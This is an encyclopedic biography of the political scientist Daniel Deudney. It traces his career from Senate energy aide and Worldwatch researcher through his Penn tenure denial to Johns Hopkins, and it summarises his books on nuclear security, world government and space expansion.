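# Daniel Deudney: career and work, from the Worldwatch Institute to Johns Hopkins

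## How did Deudney come to write about energy, nuclear weapons and space before entering academic life?

Daniel Deudney (born 1953) is an American political scientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore who writes about nuclear weapons, the planetary environment and outer space. After graduating from Yale in 1975, he worked in Washington, first as an energy aide in the US Senate and then as a researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental think tank. He took a doctorate at Princeton in 1989 and taught at the University of Pennsylvania until he left for Johns Hopkins in 1998. *Deudney to teach at Johns Hopkins* (1998), a report in Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, announced the move. His two main books are *Bounding Power* (2007), on how republics restrain violence, and *Dark Skies* (2020), a case against large-scale human expansion into space. According to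 Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney*, a biographical page, *Bounding Power* shared a prize from the American Political Science Association and a "Book of the Decade" award from the International Studies Association.

Deudney's reputation rests on an argument he has applied to one technology after another. He argues that machines now let people do violent or ecological harm on a planetary scale, and that political arrangements from an earlier age cannot keep anyone safe from them, though shared restraints on the machines might. The World Government Research Network, on whose advisory board he has served, counts him among the leading current theorists of world government, specifically a limited government for dealing with security threats. *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review of *Dark Skies* in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights a typical image, in which a war among satellites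 would take place in "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building".

Deudney most often argues against realism, the school of international relations that treats states competing for security, with no authority above them, as the basic fact of world politics. Geopolitics is the study of how geography affects politics, and Deudney's version also includes ecology and technology. Arms control means agreements by which rivals limit the number, type or use of their weapons, and the means of checking compliance.

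### Childhood and Yale

Almost everything on record about the origins of these interests comes from Deudney himself, in *Theory Talk #60*, a long 2013 interview for the international relations website Theory Talks. From about the age of six to thirteen he lived on St Simons Island, a barrier island off southern Georgia that was then largely undeveloped. The children there explored the marshes and built tree houses, which they filled with discarded electronics and treated as starships. They read Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and debated the merits of emigrating to Mars. For some of those years Deudney's father worked for an aerospace company that was building rockets for NASA's Moon programme.

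The same children practised "duck and cover" drills at school and lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. They owned the Atomic Energy Commission's manuals on nuclear effects and used the accompanying device, similar to a slide rule, to work out what would happen if a bomb fell on a nearby military base.

Deudney recalls that two later events made him realise a struggle was under way over the Earth and its future. Some years after his family moved away, an explosion at the rocket-fuel mixing plant his father had helped put into operation destroyed the plant and killed everyone in the buildings. Then, in the late 1970s, the US Navy dredged and filled an estuary where Deudney had camped, fished and hunted deer, ten to fifteen miles from the old family home, and built its east-coast base for Trident submarines, which carry nuclear missiles.

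Deudney told this story some thirty-five years later, while explaining a finished theory, so it is bound to look tidier than his life was. The submarine base also can't explain his original choice of subject, because he had already made that choice and left Yale before the Navy began work on the base. At most, the base may help explain why he turned from energy policy to weapons in the early 1980s.

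Deudney chose his subject at Yale, where he double-majored in philosophy and political science. He had been a state champion debater in high school, according to *Things I've Learned* (Nevils, 2006), an interview for the Johns Hopkins student newspaper. He brought a debater's habits to Yale, putting Marxist questions to liberal and conservative professors, and liberal and conservative questions to Marxist ones. He settled on what he called the political theory of the global and the technological, the study of which forms of government suit a world that machines have tied together. He told Nevils that nobody needed another commentary on Hobbes or Rousseau, and that somebody should instead do for the present what they had tried to do for their own times.

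In the 2013 interview, Deudney places this decision late in his sophomore (second) year. Nevils places it in his junior (third) year, as does *Deudney combines political genius clarity*, a 1997 Daily Pennsylvanian profile from his Pennsylvania period. The accounts may differ by only a few months.

### The Senate

Deudney went to Washington rather than straight to a doctoral programme because he wanted to learn how governments handled these technologies. He joined the staff of John Durkin, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, and worked on energy conservation, renewable energy and nuclear power. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 had put energy near the top of the agenda in Congress. The World Government Research Network lists two positions for him in the late 1970s, senior legislative assistant for energy and environment and then legislative director, the person who runs a senator's work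 on bills. During this job and the next, he studied part-time at George Washington University for a master's degree in science, technology and public policy.

Sources differ on how long the Senate job lasted. The 1997 profile gives three years there and three more at Worldwatch, and The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Popular poli sci prof denied tenure* (1997), from the same autumn, also gives three years for the Senate. In 2013 Deudney himself gave three and a half years for each post. Nevils quotes him as saying that he worked on Capitol Hill for "35 years", which is impossible, since he was in his early fifties and had by then also been a think-tank researcher, a doctoral student and a professor at two universities. This is most likely a misprint for "3.5 years", which would support the longer figure.

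Deudney has said that he went to Washington right after college and that he stayed for seven years, which would mean from 1975 to 1982. But he was still active there in the summer of 1983, so one of the two statements must be approximate.

The job left Deudney with a view of democracy that is unusual among critics of American security policy. He told Theory Talks that most of the problems he saw stem from the limits and failings of voters. His example in 2013 was the National Security Agency, the US electronic surveillance service, which many people then described as out of control. He thought the agency was doing more or less what elected officials had demanded, and that those officials were responding to a public that wanted security. This view gives a reformer more reason to change what people think security requires than to expose wrongdoers.

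### The Worldwatch Institute

Deudney joined the Worldwatch Institute as a senior researcher while it was still headed by its founder, Lester Brown, whom he describes as a far-sighted globalist. The institute was a small organisation that studied environmental and other global problems. The Daily Pennsylvanian quotes the phrase "fostering the evolution of an environmentally sustainable society" from its mission statement. Its publications included the Worldwatch Papers, numbered booklets that each covered a single problem and sold for two dollars. Deudney wrote three in three years, on rivers (55 pages), space (72 pages) and the security of the planet (96 pages).

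The first, *Rivers of energy* (Deudney, 1981), continued the Senate work. It examined the potential of hydropower, including dams, reservoirs and its place in developing countries. It reached specialists as well as the general public, and Turner (1982) reviewed it for the journal *Energy Policy*. Deudney then wrote a full-length book on a broader subject with a Worldwatch colleague, Christopher Flavin. *Renewable Energy: The Power to Choose*, published by Norton in New York in 1983, covered renewable sources in general and the transition to a sustainable world economy. At the time, hydropower was the only renewable source that supplied a large share of the world's electricity, but by the mid-2020s wind and solar power together supplied more.

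### Space weapons

Between the hydropower paper and the book, Deudney took up a second subject, space. *Space: The High Frontier in Perspective* (Deudney, 1982) appeared that August. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had used the phrase "high frontier" for a scheme to build giant colonies in space. In March 1982 a group under Daniel Graham, a retired general, took it as the title of a plan for 432 satellites that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight by colliding with them.

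In *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American movement for space exploration, Michaud (1986) gives the fullest independent account of what Deudney did next. He describes the 1982 paper as critical of US activities in space and unsympathetic to groups such as the L-5 Society, which promoted O'Neill's colonies. Deudney denounced "the lawlessness and escapism of the frontier mentality". This was a sharp change for a former child of the space age, though he did not oppose satellites. Michaud also records that both of Deudney's later Worldwatch papers pursued the idea of a global security system based in space. France had already proposed at the United Nations in 1978 that an international agency should run observation satellites, and others had suggested giving every country access to the satellites' observations so that no government could prepare an attack in secret.

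Deudney's writing on space was timely. In fiscal year 1982 the United States officially spent more on military space programmes than on NASA, for the first time since 1961. In June the press reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told the Air Force to deploy anti-satellite weapons within five years. Washington had many arms control groups but, according to Michaud, still had no lobby for arms control in space in 1980.

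One formed over the next two years, and Deudney was among its first members. In September 1982 Joseph Moakley, a congressman from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution calling for talks with the Soviet Union on a treaty to ban space weapons. It never passed the House, but Moakley's aide James McGovern told Michaud that it brought interested people "out of the woodwork". By December Deudney was meeting informally with three of them: John Pike, an activist who soon became the chief lobbyist on the subject, and the writers Paul Stares and Thomas Karas, who were both working on books about the military use of space.

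On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles in flight, including from orbit. Critics soon named it Star Wars. The speech also gave the small lobby a cause that the large arms control organisations could no longer ignore. By June congressional aides and lobbyists were holding weekly meetings, which Pike chaired.

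That summer, Deudney drafted language for a treaty on space weapons, close to a draft that the Union of Concerned Scientists had published in June. He and another activist, Carol Rosin, lobbied Claiborne Pell, a senator from Rhode Island who was about to lead a delegation to Moscow. After meeting the delegation in August, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called for a complete ban on space weapons and offered to stop testing anti-satellite weapons if the United States did the same. This should not be credited to Deudney's draft, because the Soviet government had already submitted its own space treaty to the United Nations in August 1981 and had reasons enough to want one. Michaud's account does establish that Deudney, then a think-tank researcher of about thirty, had become a working participant in arms control politics.

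It is less certain that Deudney also testified in Congress. Nevils writes, in an introductory passage rather than a quotation, that he appeared at the first hearing on Star Wars. That is plausible for someone with a recent publication on the subject and friends on Capitol Hill, but the student newspaper is the only source for the claim. Michaud follows Deudney's lobbying through these months and notes that several scientists testified in April and May 1983, but mentions no such appearance. The hearing may also not have been the first, because a Senate subcommittee had heard witnesses on laser weapons against missiles in December 1979 and January 1980, before the programme or its nickname existed.

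### *Whole Earth Security*

Deudney's last Worldwatch paper, *Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 1983; ERIC no. ED233950), came out in July 1983, in the middle of the lobbying. In it he went beyond space weapons to examine why advances in military technology had left people less safe. He argued that ocean-going ships, then aeroplanes and then nuclear weapons had each extended the reach of violence, and that security had declined as a result.

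He called the newest step the transparency revolution. Reconnaissance satellites, sensors and military communications had formed a web of electronic intelligence around the Earth. An enemy can try to destroy any missile it can locate, and a government that fears for its missiles has a motive to fire them early. This worried experts a good deal at the time, and Michaud notes the concern that vulnerable land-based missiles would push both superpowers towards launching on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed.

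Deudney sorted nuclear strategies by the kind of mistake that could start a war. Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), where each side can devastate the other even after suffering an attack, it would take a major political misjudgement. Under what he called nuclear utilization theories (NUTS), which treat nuclear weapons as usable instruments of war, a major human error would be enough. The third strategy, his own projection of where the competition was heading, would hand the decision to "destruction-entrusted automatic devices" (DEAD), and a major machine malfunction could then start a war.

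The scheme is memorable, and it traces the danger to the arrangement of the weapons, whereas others traced it to the intentions of governments. But it ranks causes without measuring risks. Political leaders often misjudge, while a well-built machine might rarely fail. The conclusion that each stage is more dangerous than the last therefore depends mostly on the assumption that later failures happen faster and leave less time to correct them. That assumption is reasonable for missiles that cross an ocean in half an hour.

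Deudney argued that the technology pushing the superpowers towards their most dangerous competition yet could instead be the basis of an alternative security system, combined with what the paper calls good neighbour politics. He looked for safety in rivals who could watch each other closely enough to hold back, whereas Reagan, in his speech four months earlier, had looked for it in new weapons that would stop the old ones. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, observed in 1984 that people at both ends of the political spectrum were reacting against deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation.

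A ban on anti-satellite weapons would depend on monitoring, and in April 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it seriously doubted whether anyone could verify one. The objection was reasonable, since the American weapon was a small device that an aircraft could launch, much harder to count from orbit than a missile silo. But Robert Buchheim, who had led the American delegation for most of the talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979, said that the two governments had come much closer to an agreement than the public knew. Those talks lapsed as relations worsened, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the two sides never settled whether a ban could be verified.

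Deudney told Theory Talks that he first set out the basic ideas of his later theory in *Whole Earth Security*. The work came near the end of his time in Washington, which he later called "an extended research field-trip". While among the activists, he had been struck by John Maynard Keynes's remark that practical people are often in the grip of some dead academic scribbler. He concluded that the scribblers behind thinking on nuclear weapons were the realists, because officials and citizens alike turned to realist assumptions as soon as security came up, and that no draft treaty would change this. So he left to study for a doctorate at Princeton. The decision mystified many of his activist friends, and those in politics thought it utter folly.

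## What happened at Princeton, Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins?

Deudney went to Princeton to change the realist assumptions behind nuclear policy. This was slow work, because scholars and their students have to accept a new theory of security before it can influence a government. He finished his doctorate in 1989 but did not publish the full theory until 2007, and he lost a job because of the delay.

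### Princeton

Deudney concentrated on international relations, political theory and military history. The four teachers he named to Theory Talks had very different interests. Robert Gilpin, a leading realist, explained world politics by the rise and decline of dominant powers. Richard Falk, an international lawyer, worked on alternatives to the system of sovereign states. Barry Posen studied military strategy, and Sheldon Wolin was a historian of political thought and a theorist of democracy. Deudney still had a debater's liking for strong opponents, so Gilpin was probably as useful to him as Falk.

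Deudney has given two titles for his dissertation. In 1990, a year after finishing it, he cited it as *Global Geopolitics: Materialist World Order Theories of the Late 19th and Early 20th Centuries*. In 2013 he remembered it as *Global Orders*, with a subtitle about theories of the "global-industrial era" from 1890 to 1945. The correct title is *Global Geopolitics*, which the library catalogue WorldCat also lists (1989), with a longer subtitle that begins "a reconstruction, interpretation, and evaluation". *Global Orders* may have been a working title or a slip of memory.

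"Materialist" here describes theories that explain political arrangements by physical conditions such as distance, terrain, resources and machines. Deudney read the writers of the period as rivals in one debate over which political order would suit a world that industry had made smaller. One chapter, headed "Panregional Superstates", dealt with the German general turned geographer Karl Haushofer, the American writer James Burnham and the British historian E. H. Carr. Deudney thought the realists and imperialists had the weaker case and preferred the internationalist arguments of the novelist H. G. Wells and the philosopher John Dewey.

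Wells stayed important to Deudney. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he credited Wells with making technology central to a subject that had mostly been about geography. He also found in Wells the idea that a world government need not look like an enlarged nation-state. But he thought Wells was badly wrong about capitalism and central planning, and did not foresee the environmental damage industry would do.

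Deudney came to reject attempts to derive politics from a complete account of reality, because some of the thinkers who made them, including Martin Heidegger and many Marxists, had supported disastrous regimes or movements. He thought their bad politics counted against their philosophy, though it normally would not, because they had themselves insisted that the two were connected. He preferred Aristotle, Hume, Montesquieu and Dewey, who expected less of theory, and he liked that some of them paid attention to material circumstances.

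He also kept up his activism. He joined the Program on Nuclear Policy Alternatives at the university's Center for Energy and Environmental Studies, then headed by Frank von Hippel, a physicist and major figure in the arms control movement. Deudney held a postdoctoral post there while Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, and he visited the country several times. He had earlier worked in Washington to keep weapons out of space, and he now organised workshops in Moscow and Washington on large-scale US-Soviet cooperation in space. By his account, they brought together many of the key people in the field from both sides. He gave no dates for the workshops and did not say whether any joint project followed.

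### The University of Pennsylvania

Deudney became an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania in 1991. Although he had once lobbied against space weapons, he had also consulted for the State and Defense departments and the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his 1997 profile in The Daily Pennsylvanian.

He was popular with students. In autumn 1997, 374 of them registered for his course on international relations theory, up from 325 the year before, and his spring course on the politics of the global environment had a cap of 250. He gave the class an outline of each lecture. He also taught a small seminar on republicanism. In the 1996 edition of the Penn Course Review, 245 students rated him about 3.6 out of 4 for the theory course. That April he won a Lindback Award, Penn's prize for distinguished teaching. Penn Arts & Sciences' *1996 SAS Faculty Honors* (1996) lists only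 two other winners in the school.

"The Philadelphian System", his 1995 article on the American founding in the journal *International Organization*, had won a best-article prize from the American Political Science Association. He was also working on six books, one of them with a Penn colleague, John Ikenberry.

### The tenure case

Deudney came up for tenure, a permanent appointment, in his sixth year at Penn. An assistant professor who is denied tenure normally has to leave. The Political Science Department supported him unanimously, and the personnel committee of the School of Arts and Sciences recommended him. The final decision lay with the Provost's Staff Conference, a committee under the university's chief academic officer, which met in closed session in May 1997 and turned him down.

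The public learned the committee's reasons only secondhand. When Reiss reported the decision in the student newspaper that autumn, professors and students were still guessing that it had to do with publications. By the following spring, Deudney and several administrators were blaming his lack of a book. In July 1998, The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Rousseau brings IR strength to depleted Poli Sci Dept* attributed the same explanation to several department and university officials.

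Deudney still had no scholarly book of his own. *Renewable Energy* was a co-written survey from his Worldwatch years. *Contested Grounds*, a collection on environmental conflict that he co-edited, came out in 1998, too late to help.

His colleagues called the decision shocking. Avery Goldstein, a professor in the department, told Reiss that Deudney was "a brilliant scholar, star teacher and wonderful colleague" and thought the case for him was obvious. Another professor, Jack Nagel, suspected that the committee had given no credit for teaching, although the administration had been stressing its importance. Ikenberry said that Deudney was one of the main reasons he had come to Penn. An anonymous graduate student complained of a double standard, claiming that at least five tenured members of the department had contributed nothing in 25 years.

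The student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, sided with Deudney in an editorial, arguing that Penn was trying to rebuild a struggling department while driving out a leading member of its strongest group, the international relations specialists. It added that Edward Breuer, a religion scholar recently denied tenure, was also a Lindback winner. *Too little weight for teaching* (1998), a student's column in the same paper, listed Deudney among "past casualties of tenure" and called the university's practice inscrutable.

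The committee had a respectable case, though. Penn regarded itself as a research university, and Samuel Preston, dean of the School of Arts and Sciences, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that junior professors knew the bar for tenure was very high. Richard Beeman, dean of the College, said that fewer than half of assistant professors stayed on with tenure. One of Deudney's colleagues, Marissa Golden, already had a contract for her first book but left for another college that year, partly because she doubted she would qualify. A student columnist also defended the committee in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Good teachers and researchers* (1997), arguing that a university without strong researchers would have good teachers but no innovators.

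The department's members had held their doctorates for an average of 26 years, and its chair, Ian Lustick, admitted that some of the longest-serving had stopped publishing in leading journals. Deudney's supporters could fairly ask why he should meet a standard that many of his seniors did not. But this problem also gave the university good reason to want finished work before it made another permanent appointment.

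The committee seems to have been right about the timetable. In March 1998 The Daily Pennsylvanian described the six manuscripts as nearly complete, and the anonymous graduate student had predicted that Deudney would leave and start "publishing like a madman". But his first scholarly book under his own name alone, *Bounding Power*, did not come out until 2007, almost ten years after the vote. It won two major prizes, which suggests that his department, whose members knew the work best, was right about its quality.

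In autumn 1997 Lustick planned to submit a formal request for reconsideration in January. He was optimistic but acknowledged that such appeals very rarely succeed. In the end nobody filed the request. Deudney's tenure file had not changed since the spring, so the committee would have reviewed the same evidence, and by March Deudney had accepted another job.

Penn gave his course on international relations theory to David Rousseau, a new assistant professor from the State University of New York at Buffalo. Seven years later, in 2005, Rousseau also failed to get tenure. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Students start petition to get prof tenured* (2005) describes how an admiring student collected 100 signatures and asked the administration to review the decision. Popularity with students was evidently not enough to get either man tenure, though two cases can't show how Penn weighed teaching in general.

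### Johns Hopkins

Deudney had other job offers from Johns Hopkins, the University of Toronto and the University of Southern California, and all three were willing to speed up their tenure procedures for him. Hopkins offered promotion to associate professor, a 10 per cent raise, a 50 per cent larger research budget and a bigger office. He would also teach three courses a year there instead of four, which mattered because he had six unfinished books.

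He told The Daily Pennsylvanian that Hopkins had a much stronger political science department, but that "the ultimate reason" for his choice was that it was close to Washington. Deudney, who had left politics for scholarship fifteen years earlier, planned to live in Washington and commute to Baltimore.

Deudney also said that tenure did not matter much to him and that he would very probably have left Penn even if he had been promoted. Anyone in his position might say so, but his complaint about the "weak and unsettled state" of Penn's department had a solid basis. The department was about half the size of the average top-ten department, which had 42 professors, and that spring it was preparing to lose six members, including Deudney and four who were about to retire.

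At Hopkins he again attracted a following. In 2006 Nevils reported that he was lecturing on global security, international politics and terrorism, and that a Facebook group in his honour had 115 members. He also taught students terms he had invented, including "negarchy", a political order of mutual restraints that is neither anarchy nor hierarchy. He defended these terms by arguing that existing political terms carry too many associations to be used without constant qualification. He told Nevils that *Bounding Power* would contain many of the diagrams his students already knew, so he had been teaching parts of the theory before he published it.

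He has also taught on world government, which few other universities cover at any length. In the 2016 interview, Deudney said this was because most scholars take the phrase to mean a single world state, and social scientists do not study things that do not exist. He thought that anyone who studied international organisations was studying world government in a looser sense.

He probably became a full professor between 2007 and 2016. An author's note for *Bounding Power*, reproduced by the e-book lending service Hoopla, describes him as an associate professor, and the biography printed with the 2016 interview lists him as a professor. In 2010–11 he was a senior research fellow at the Transatlantic Academy, part of the German Marshall Fund in Washington.

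### Honours and present position

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Best Article in History and Politics, for "The Philadelphian System" | American Political Science Association |
| 1996 | Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching | University of Pennsylvania |
| 2001 | George E. Owens Teaching Award | Johns Hopkins University |
| 2005 | Excellence in Teaching Award | Johns Hopkins University Alumni Association |
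| 2008 | Jervis-Schroeder Award, for *Bounding Power* (shared) | American Political Science Association |
| 2010 | Book of the Decade Award, for *Bounding Power* (shared) | International Studies Association |

Global Governance Forum credits Deudney with four major teaching awards, one more than the table can identify.

He shared both prizes for *Bounding Power*, although some short biographies leave this out. The American Political Science Association's *Jervis-Schroeder Award Winners* lists him for 2008 jointly with Etel Solingen, who won for *Nuclear Logics*. The second award was for the book published between 2000 and 2009 that had, or promised to have, the broadest impact on international studies, according to the announcement quoted in Duck of Minerva's *ISA Book of the Decade*. Princeton University Press calls *Bounding Power* a co-winner on its page for the book. The other winner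 was almost certainly Joshua Goldstein's *War and Gender* (2001), which holds the same award for the same decade.

Global Governance Forum lists Deudney, now 73, as Professor of Political Science at Johns Hopkins. His current projects are *Pax Atomica*, on nuclear arms control and limited government, and *Home Rules*, on republican government for the whole planet. He still takes a long time to write books. *Pax Atomica* was already among his projects in 2016, and a biography for the conference series Cyber Dialogue listed *Home Rules* in 2014.

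## What do the main books argue, and how did they grow out of the early work?

Deudney had worked on both the environment and weapons at Worldwatch. In 1990 he argued that governments should keep the two subjects apart, which put him at odds with some of his former allies.

### The environment and national security

Several American environmentalists wanted governments to treat environmental damage as a threat to national security, hoping they would respond with the money and urgency they give to defence. They included Jessica Tuchman Mathews of the World Resources Institute and Lester Brown, Deudney's former director at Worldwatch. Politicians were starting to agree. Senator Al Gore proposed a "strategic environment initiative", and Congress adopted a $200 million plan to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

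Deudney objected in a 1990 article in the journal *Millennium*, and in a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. He thought environmental damage was a grave problem but had little in common with war. Armies do harm on purpose, whereas pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities. Polluters and their victims often live in the same country. Military organisations are secretive and hierarchical and train specialists to kill, while environmental repair needs almost everyone to change how they farm, build and dispose of waste.

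He worried most that security institutions would bring their habits with them, especially that of dividing the world into "us" and "them". Americans might come to resent deforestation in Brazil more than they cared about restoring their own forests. He also doubted that a sense of crisis would last long enough to change everyday behaviour, or that it would produce good policy. He cited the energy crisis, which led to expensive failures such as the synthetic fuels programme when he was a Senate energy aide.

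Deudney also did not expect many wars over resources. Countries could buy what they needed through trade, conquest had become very difficult, and industry could increasingly make things from plentiful materials such as iron, aluminium and silicon. Even sharing a river might encourage peace, because a country that builds a large dam has an expensive structure its neighbour could attack. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, but Deudney considered this an exception, since few countries had as much oil and as small an army as Kuwait.

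*On the Threshold* (1991), an early study by the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon of how environmental change might cause conflict, cited Deudney's 1990 article as the sceptical view. Homer-Dixon went on to argue that shortages of cropland, water and forests contribute indirectly to violence inside poor countries. Deudney's case was weaker on such violence, because he had concentrated on war between states and had suggested that a regional disaster might hardly disturb the rest of the world.

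*Contested Grounds* (Deudney and Matthew, 1999) includes both sides in one book. The publisher gives April 1999 as the date, but Deudney's biographies give 1998. Homer-Dixon contributed a chapter, and Deudney wrote a history of theories about nature's influence on politics, starting with the ancient Greeks. A later editor in the field, writing for New Security Beat, called the collection important but dated.

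Richard Matthew, the co-editor, was more favourable to "environmental security" than Deudney. His *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* (2002) argued that the idea had led the American military to clean up its bases and had brought intelligence analysts and civilian scientists together to study archived satellite images of forests and climate, though he conceded that this collaboration had not been entirely successful. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a post by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added that military electronics depend on materials such as indium that have no easy substitute. It concluded that "Mathews won", since the Pentagon had by then made the environment part of its planning.

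CNAS was right about indium, and Deudney had overstated how easily industry can switch materials. But the Pentagon's interest shows only that his opponents won the political argument. It doesn't show that he was wrong, because he had warned about what would happen if the military took up the subject. Matthew's examples are better evidence against him, since they describe useful environmental work done with military resources.

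Deudney preferred to reverse the relationship and "environmentalize security", as he told Theory Talks. In the 1950s scientists learned that fallout from nuclear tests was collecting in living things, including children's teeth. Public alarm helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In this case, knowledge of the environment changed military policy. The example is fair, though the treaty allowed underground testing to continue, so the weapons laboratories gave up less than it might seem.

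### *Bounding Power*

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of a government above states, not necessarily disorder. While reading for his doctorate, Deudney concluded that Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of anarchy, had given no real place in his theory to geography and weapons, which determine how much harm states can do to one another.

*Bounding Power* (2007) looks for the missing part in older political thought. Realists claim Thucydides, Machiavelli, Hobbes and Rousseau as their ancestors. Deudney argues that the main Western tradition of thinking about security was republican, and that both realists and liberals inherited fragments of it. His "republican security theory", which is unrelated to the US Republican Party, holds that people need protection both from violence between groups and from their own rulers. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book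 in *Ethics & International Affairs*, called it a "masterly contribution" to the revival of classical political theory.

The argument begins with violence interdependence, Deudney's term for the degree to which actors can do violent harm to one another. He grades it as absent, weak, strong or intense. When it is weak or strong, anarchy is tolerable, because states can survive without a common government even though they may fight terrible wars. When it is intense, they need a common government to survive. People who live close enough to kill each other in their sleep need a government, whereas kingdoms separated by mountains and slow roads may manage without one. As weapons improve, people can destroy one another over a larger area, so a larger area needs some kind of government.

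Deudney thinks that realists discuss violence without asking how this changes, while liberals discuss interdependence but mostly mean trade and institutions.

Government is dangerous too, since an unchecked ruler may kill more people than a foreign army would. Deudney pictures political orders as a triangle, with anarchy, hierarchy, and negarchy, his system of mutual restraints, at the corners. Scholars usually picture a line from anarchy to hierarchy, where reducing one means increasing the other. Negarchy allows states to leave anarchy without submitting to a ruler.

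His worked example is the American union between 1787 and 1861, the subject of his 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*. The union fell between a full state and a group of independent countries. It had no monopoly of legitimate violence, and the member states kept their own militias. But the Constitution forbade the states to make treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep troops or warships in peacetime. The Constitution therefore worked partly as an arms control agreement, and power remained divided between the states and the federal government.

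Deudney acknowledges that the system depended partly on its time and place and that the Civil War ended it. That ending is awkward for the theory, because the restraints lasted 74 years and then failed in a war over slavery that killed more than 600,000 people. A similar arrangement for nuclear weapons would have to last much longer, since there might be no chance to recover from even one failure.

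### A world government without a world state

Deudney argues that nuclear weapons have made violence interdependence intense everywhere, so anarchy among states is no longer safe. In the past, larger states usually formed when one power conquered its neighbours or several united against an outsider. Neither way works now, he argues, because countries with nuclear weapons can destroy but hardly conquer one another, and the world as a whole has no outside enemy.

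Deudney therefore expects any safe world government to consist of restraints that gain authority as states reduce their weapons and make them slower to use. One proposal in *Bounding Power* would give an international agency part of the codes needed to launch a nuclear weapon. Deudney thinks the realist advice that states gather and mobilise as much force as they can made sense when weapons were scarce and slow, but is dangerous now that they are plentiful and fast.

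The historian Campbell Craig agrees that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but rejects this remedy. He makes two objections in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2018). The first is that nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so no government would disarm while it suspected a rival of keeping a few. An agency powerful enough to remove that suspicion would become the hierarchical state that Deudney wants to avoid. In 1946, when the United States was considering international control of atomic weapons, its military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough.

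Craig's second objection is that only the United States could build the liberal order Deudney envisions. Russia and China would see it as American domination and refuse to join, much as Stalin rejected the American plan of 1946. This objection depends partly on what Deudney has written with John Ikenberry about American strategy. The objection about hidden weapons is more serious because it would apply even if every nuclear power were a liberal democracy. Craig proposes a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but he admits that countries will not accept a world state that a single power effectively controls.

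Deudney returned to the subject in "Going Critical" (2019), which followed Craig's article in the same journal issue. His clearest answer to the problem of cheating is in a later chapter, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), though he does not present it as a reply to Craig. He proposes that states dismantle every deployed nuclear weapon but keep the means to rebuild some, at heavily protected sites that other states could monitor. A government that had hidden a few bombs would gain much less, since its rivals could rearm. This weakens Craig's objection but does not remove it, because in a crisis each side might rush to rebuild, and whoever finished first would briefly have the only usable arsenal.

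Deudney used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform. In 2016 he said he was "less confident that 'the deluge will lead to the covenant'", and feared that nuclear use might instead lead to more arms racing and further use. He has always described his work as asking which arrangements would keep people safe, rather than predicting which ones they will adopt. Still, his change of mind cast doubt on the only route to reform that did not depend on persuading governments in time.

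Deudney's best evidence that persuasion can work is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. The 2024 chapter describes how Gorbachev and his advisers revised Soviet doctrine to put the survival of humanity above class conflict, and then negotiated large cuts in nuclear weapons with Ronald Reagan. Deudney accepts that the Cold War ended for many reasons. Still, a nuclear superpower acted on ideas close to his own, though this required an unusual leader on each side.

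### *Dark Skies*

*Dark Skies* (2020) returns to space, the subject of Deudney's 1982 Worldwatch paper. He calls the belief that large-scale human expansion into space is both feasible and desirable "space expansionism". Engineers and economists had studied at length whether such expansion was feasible, but Deudney thought nobody had systematically examined whether it was desirable.

Deudney begins with ballistic missiles, which travel through space to reach their targets and which he considers the most consequential space programme so far. According to New Books Network's summary of *Dark Skies*, he thinks the main result of the Space Age has been to make nuclear war more likely. Nuclear arms control has dealt mostly with missiles and other delivery systems rather than warheads, so he counts much of it as arms control in space, and as the most useful thing anyone has done there.

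Deudney's claim that missiles have made nuclear war more likely is open to challenge. Missiles shortened the time for decisions, but they also allowed countries to put nuclear weapons on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find. A government whose submarines would survive an attack has less reason to fire first. Deudney has also said that nobody can estimate the probability of nuclear war with confidence, which makes it hard to be sure that missiles have raised it.

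Deudney next argues from geography that space is a "lid" on the Earth rather than a frontier. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so near space is small in practical terms, and using it ties countries more closely together. Beyond near space, distance and harsh conditions make settlement extremely difficult.

He expects political trouble if people try to expand into space. Very large structures in orbit would either require a world government or create one, and that government could easily be hierarchical. Colonies are more likely to be "micro-totalitarian" than free, since the residents of a sealed habitat would depend on whoever ran the machines for their air and water.

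Deudney argues that space colonies could make human extinction more likely, whereas advocates of expansion often say that colonies would insure humanity against a disaster on Earth. Before the last five centuries of exploration and trade, human societies lived largely apart. Settling the solar system would separate them again, this time with far more powerful technology, and would put Earth at a disadvantage. Colonists would also diverge biologically, perhaps quickly with the help of genetic engineering, until several intelligent species shared the solar system. In the terms of *Bounding Power*, this would recreate anarchy among societies able to destroy one another. Deudney favours a smaller space programme that serves the Earth and helps to control weapons.

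In a 2022 review for *Science & Global Security*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford called *Dark Skies* "important and thought-provoking." Even Centauri Dreams, a website devoted to interstellar flight, published a long review by the engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) and advised its readers to understand their opponents' arguments. The reviewer for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, complained that Deudney never defined his "space expansionists" concretely.

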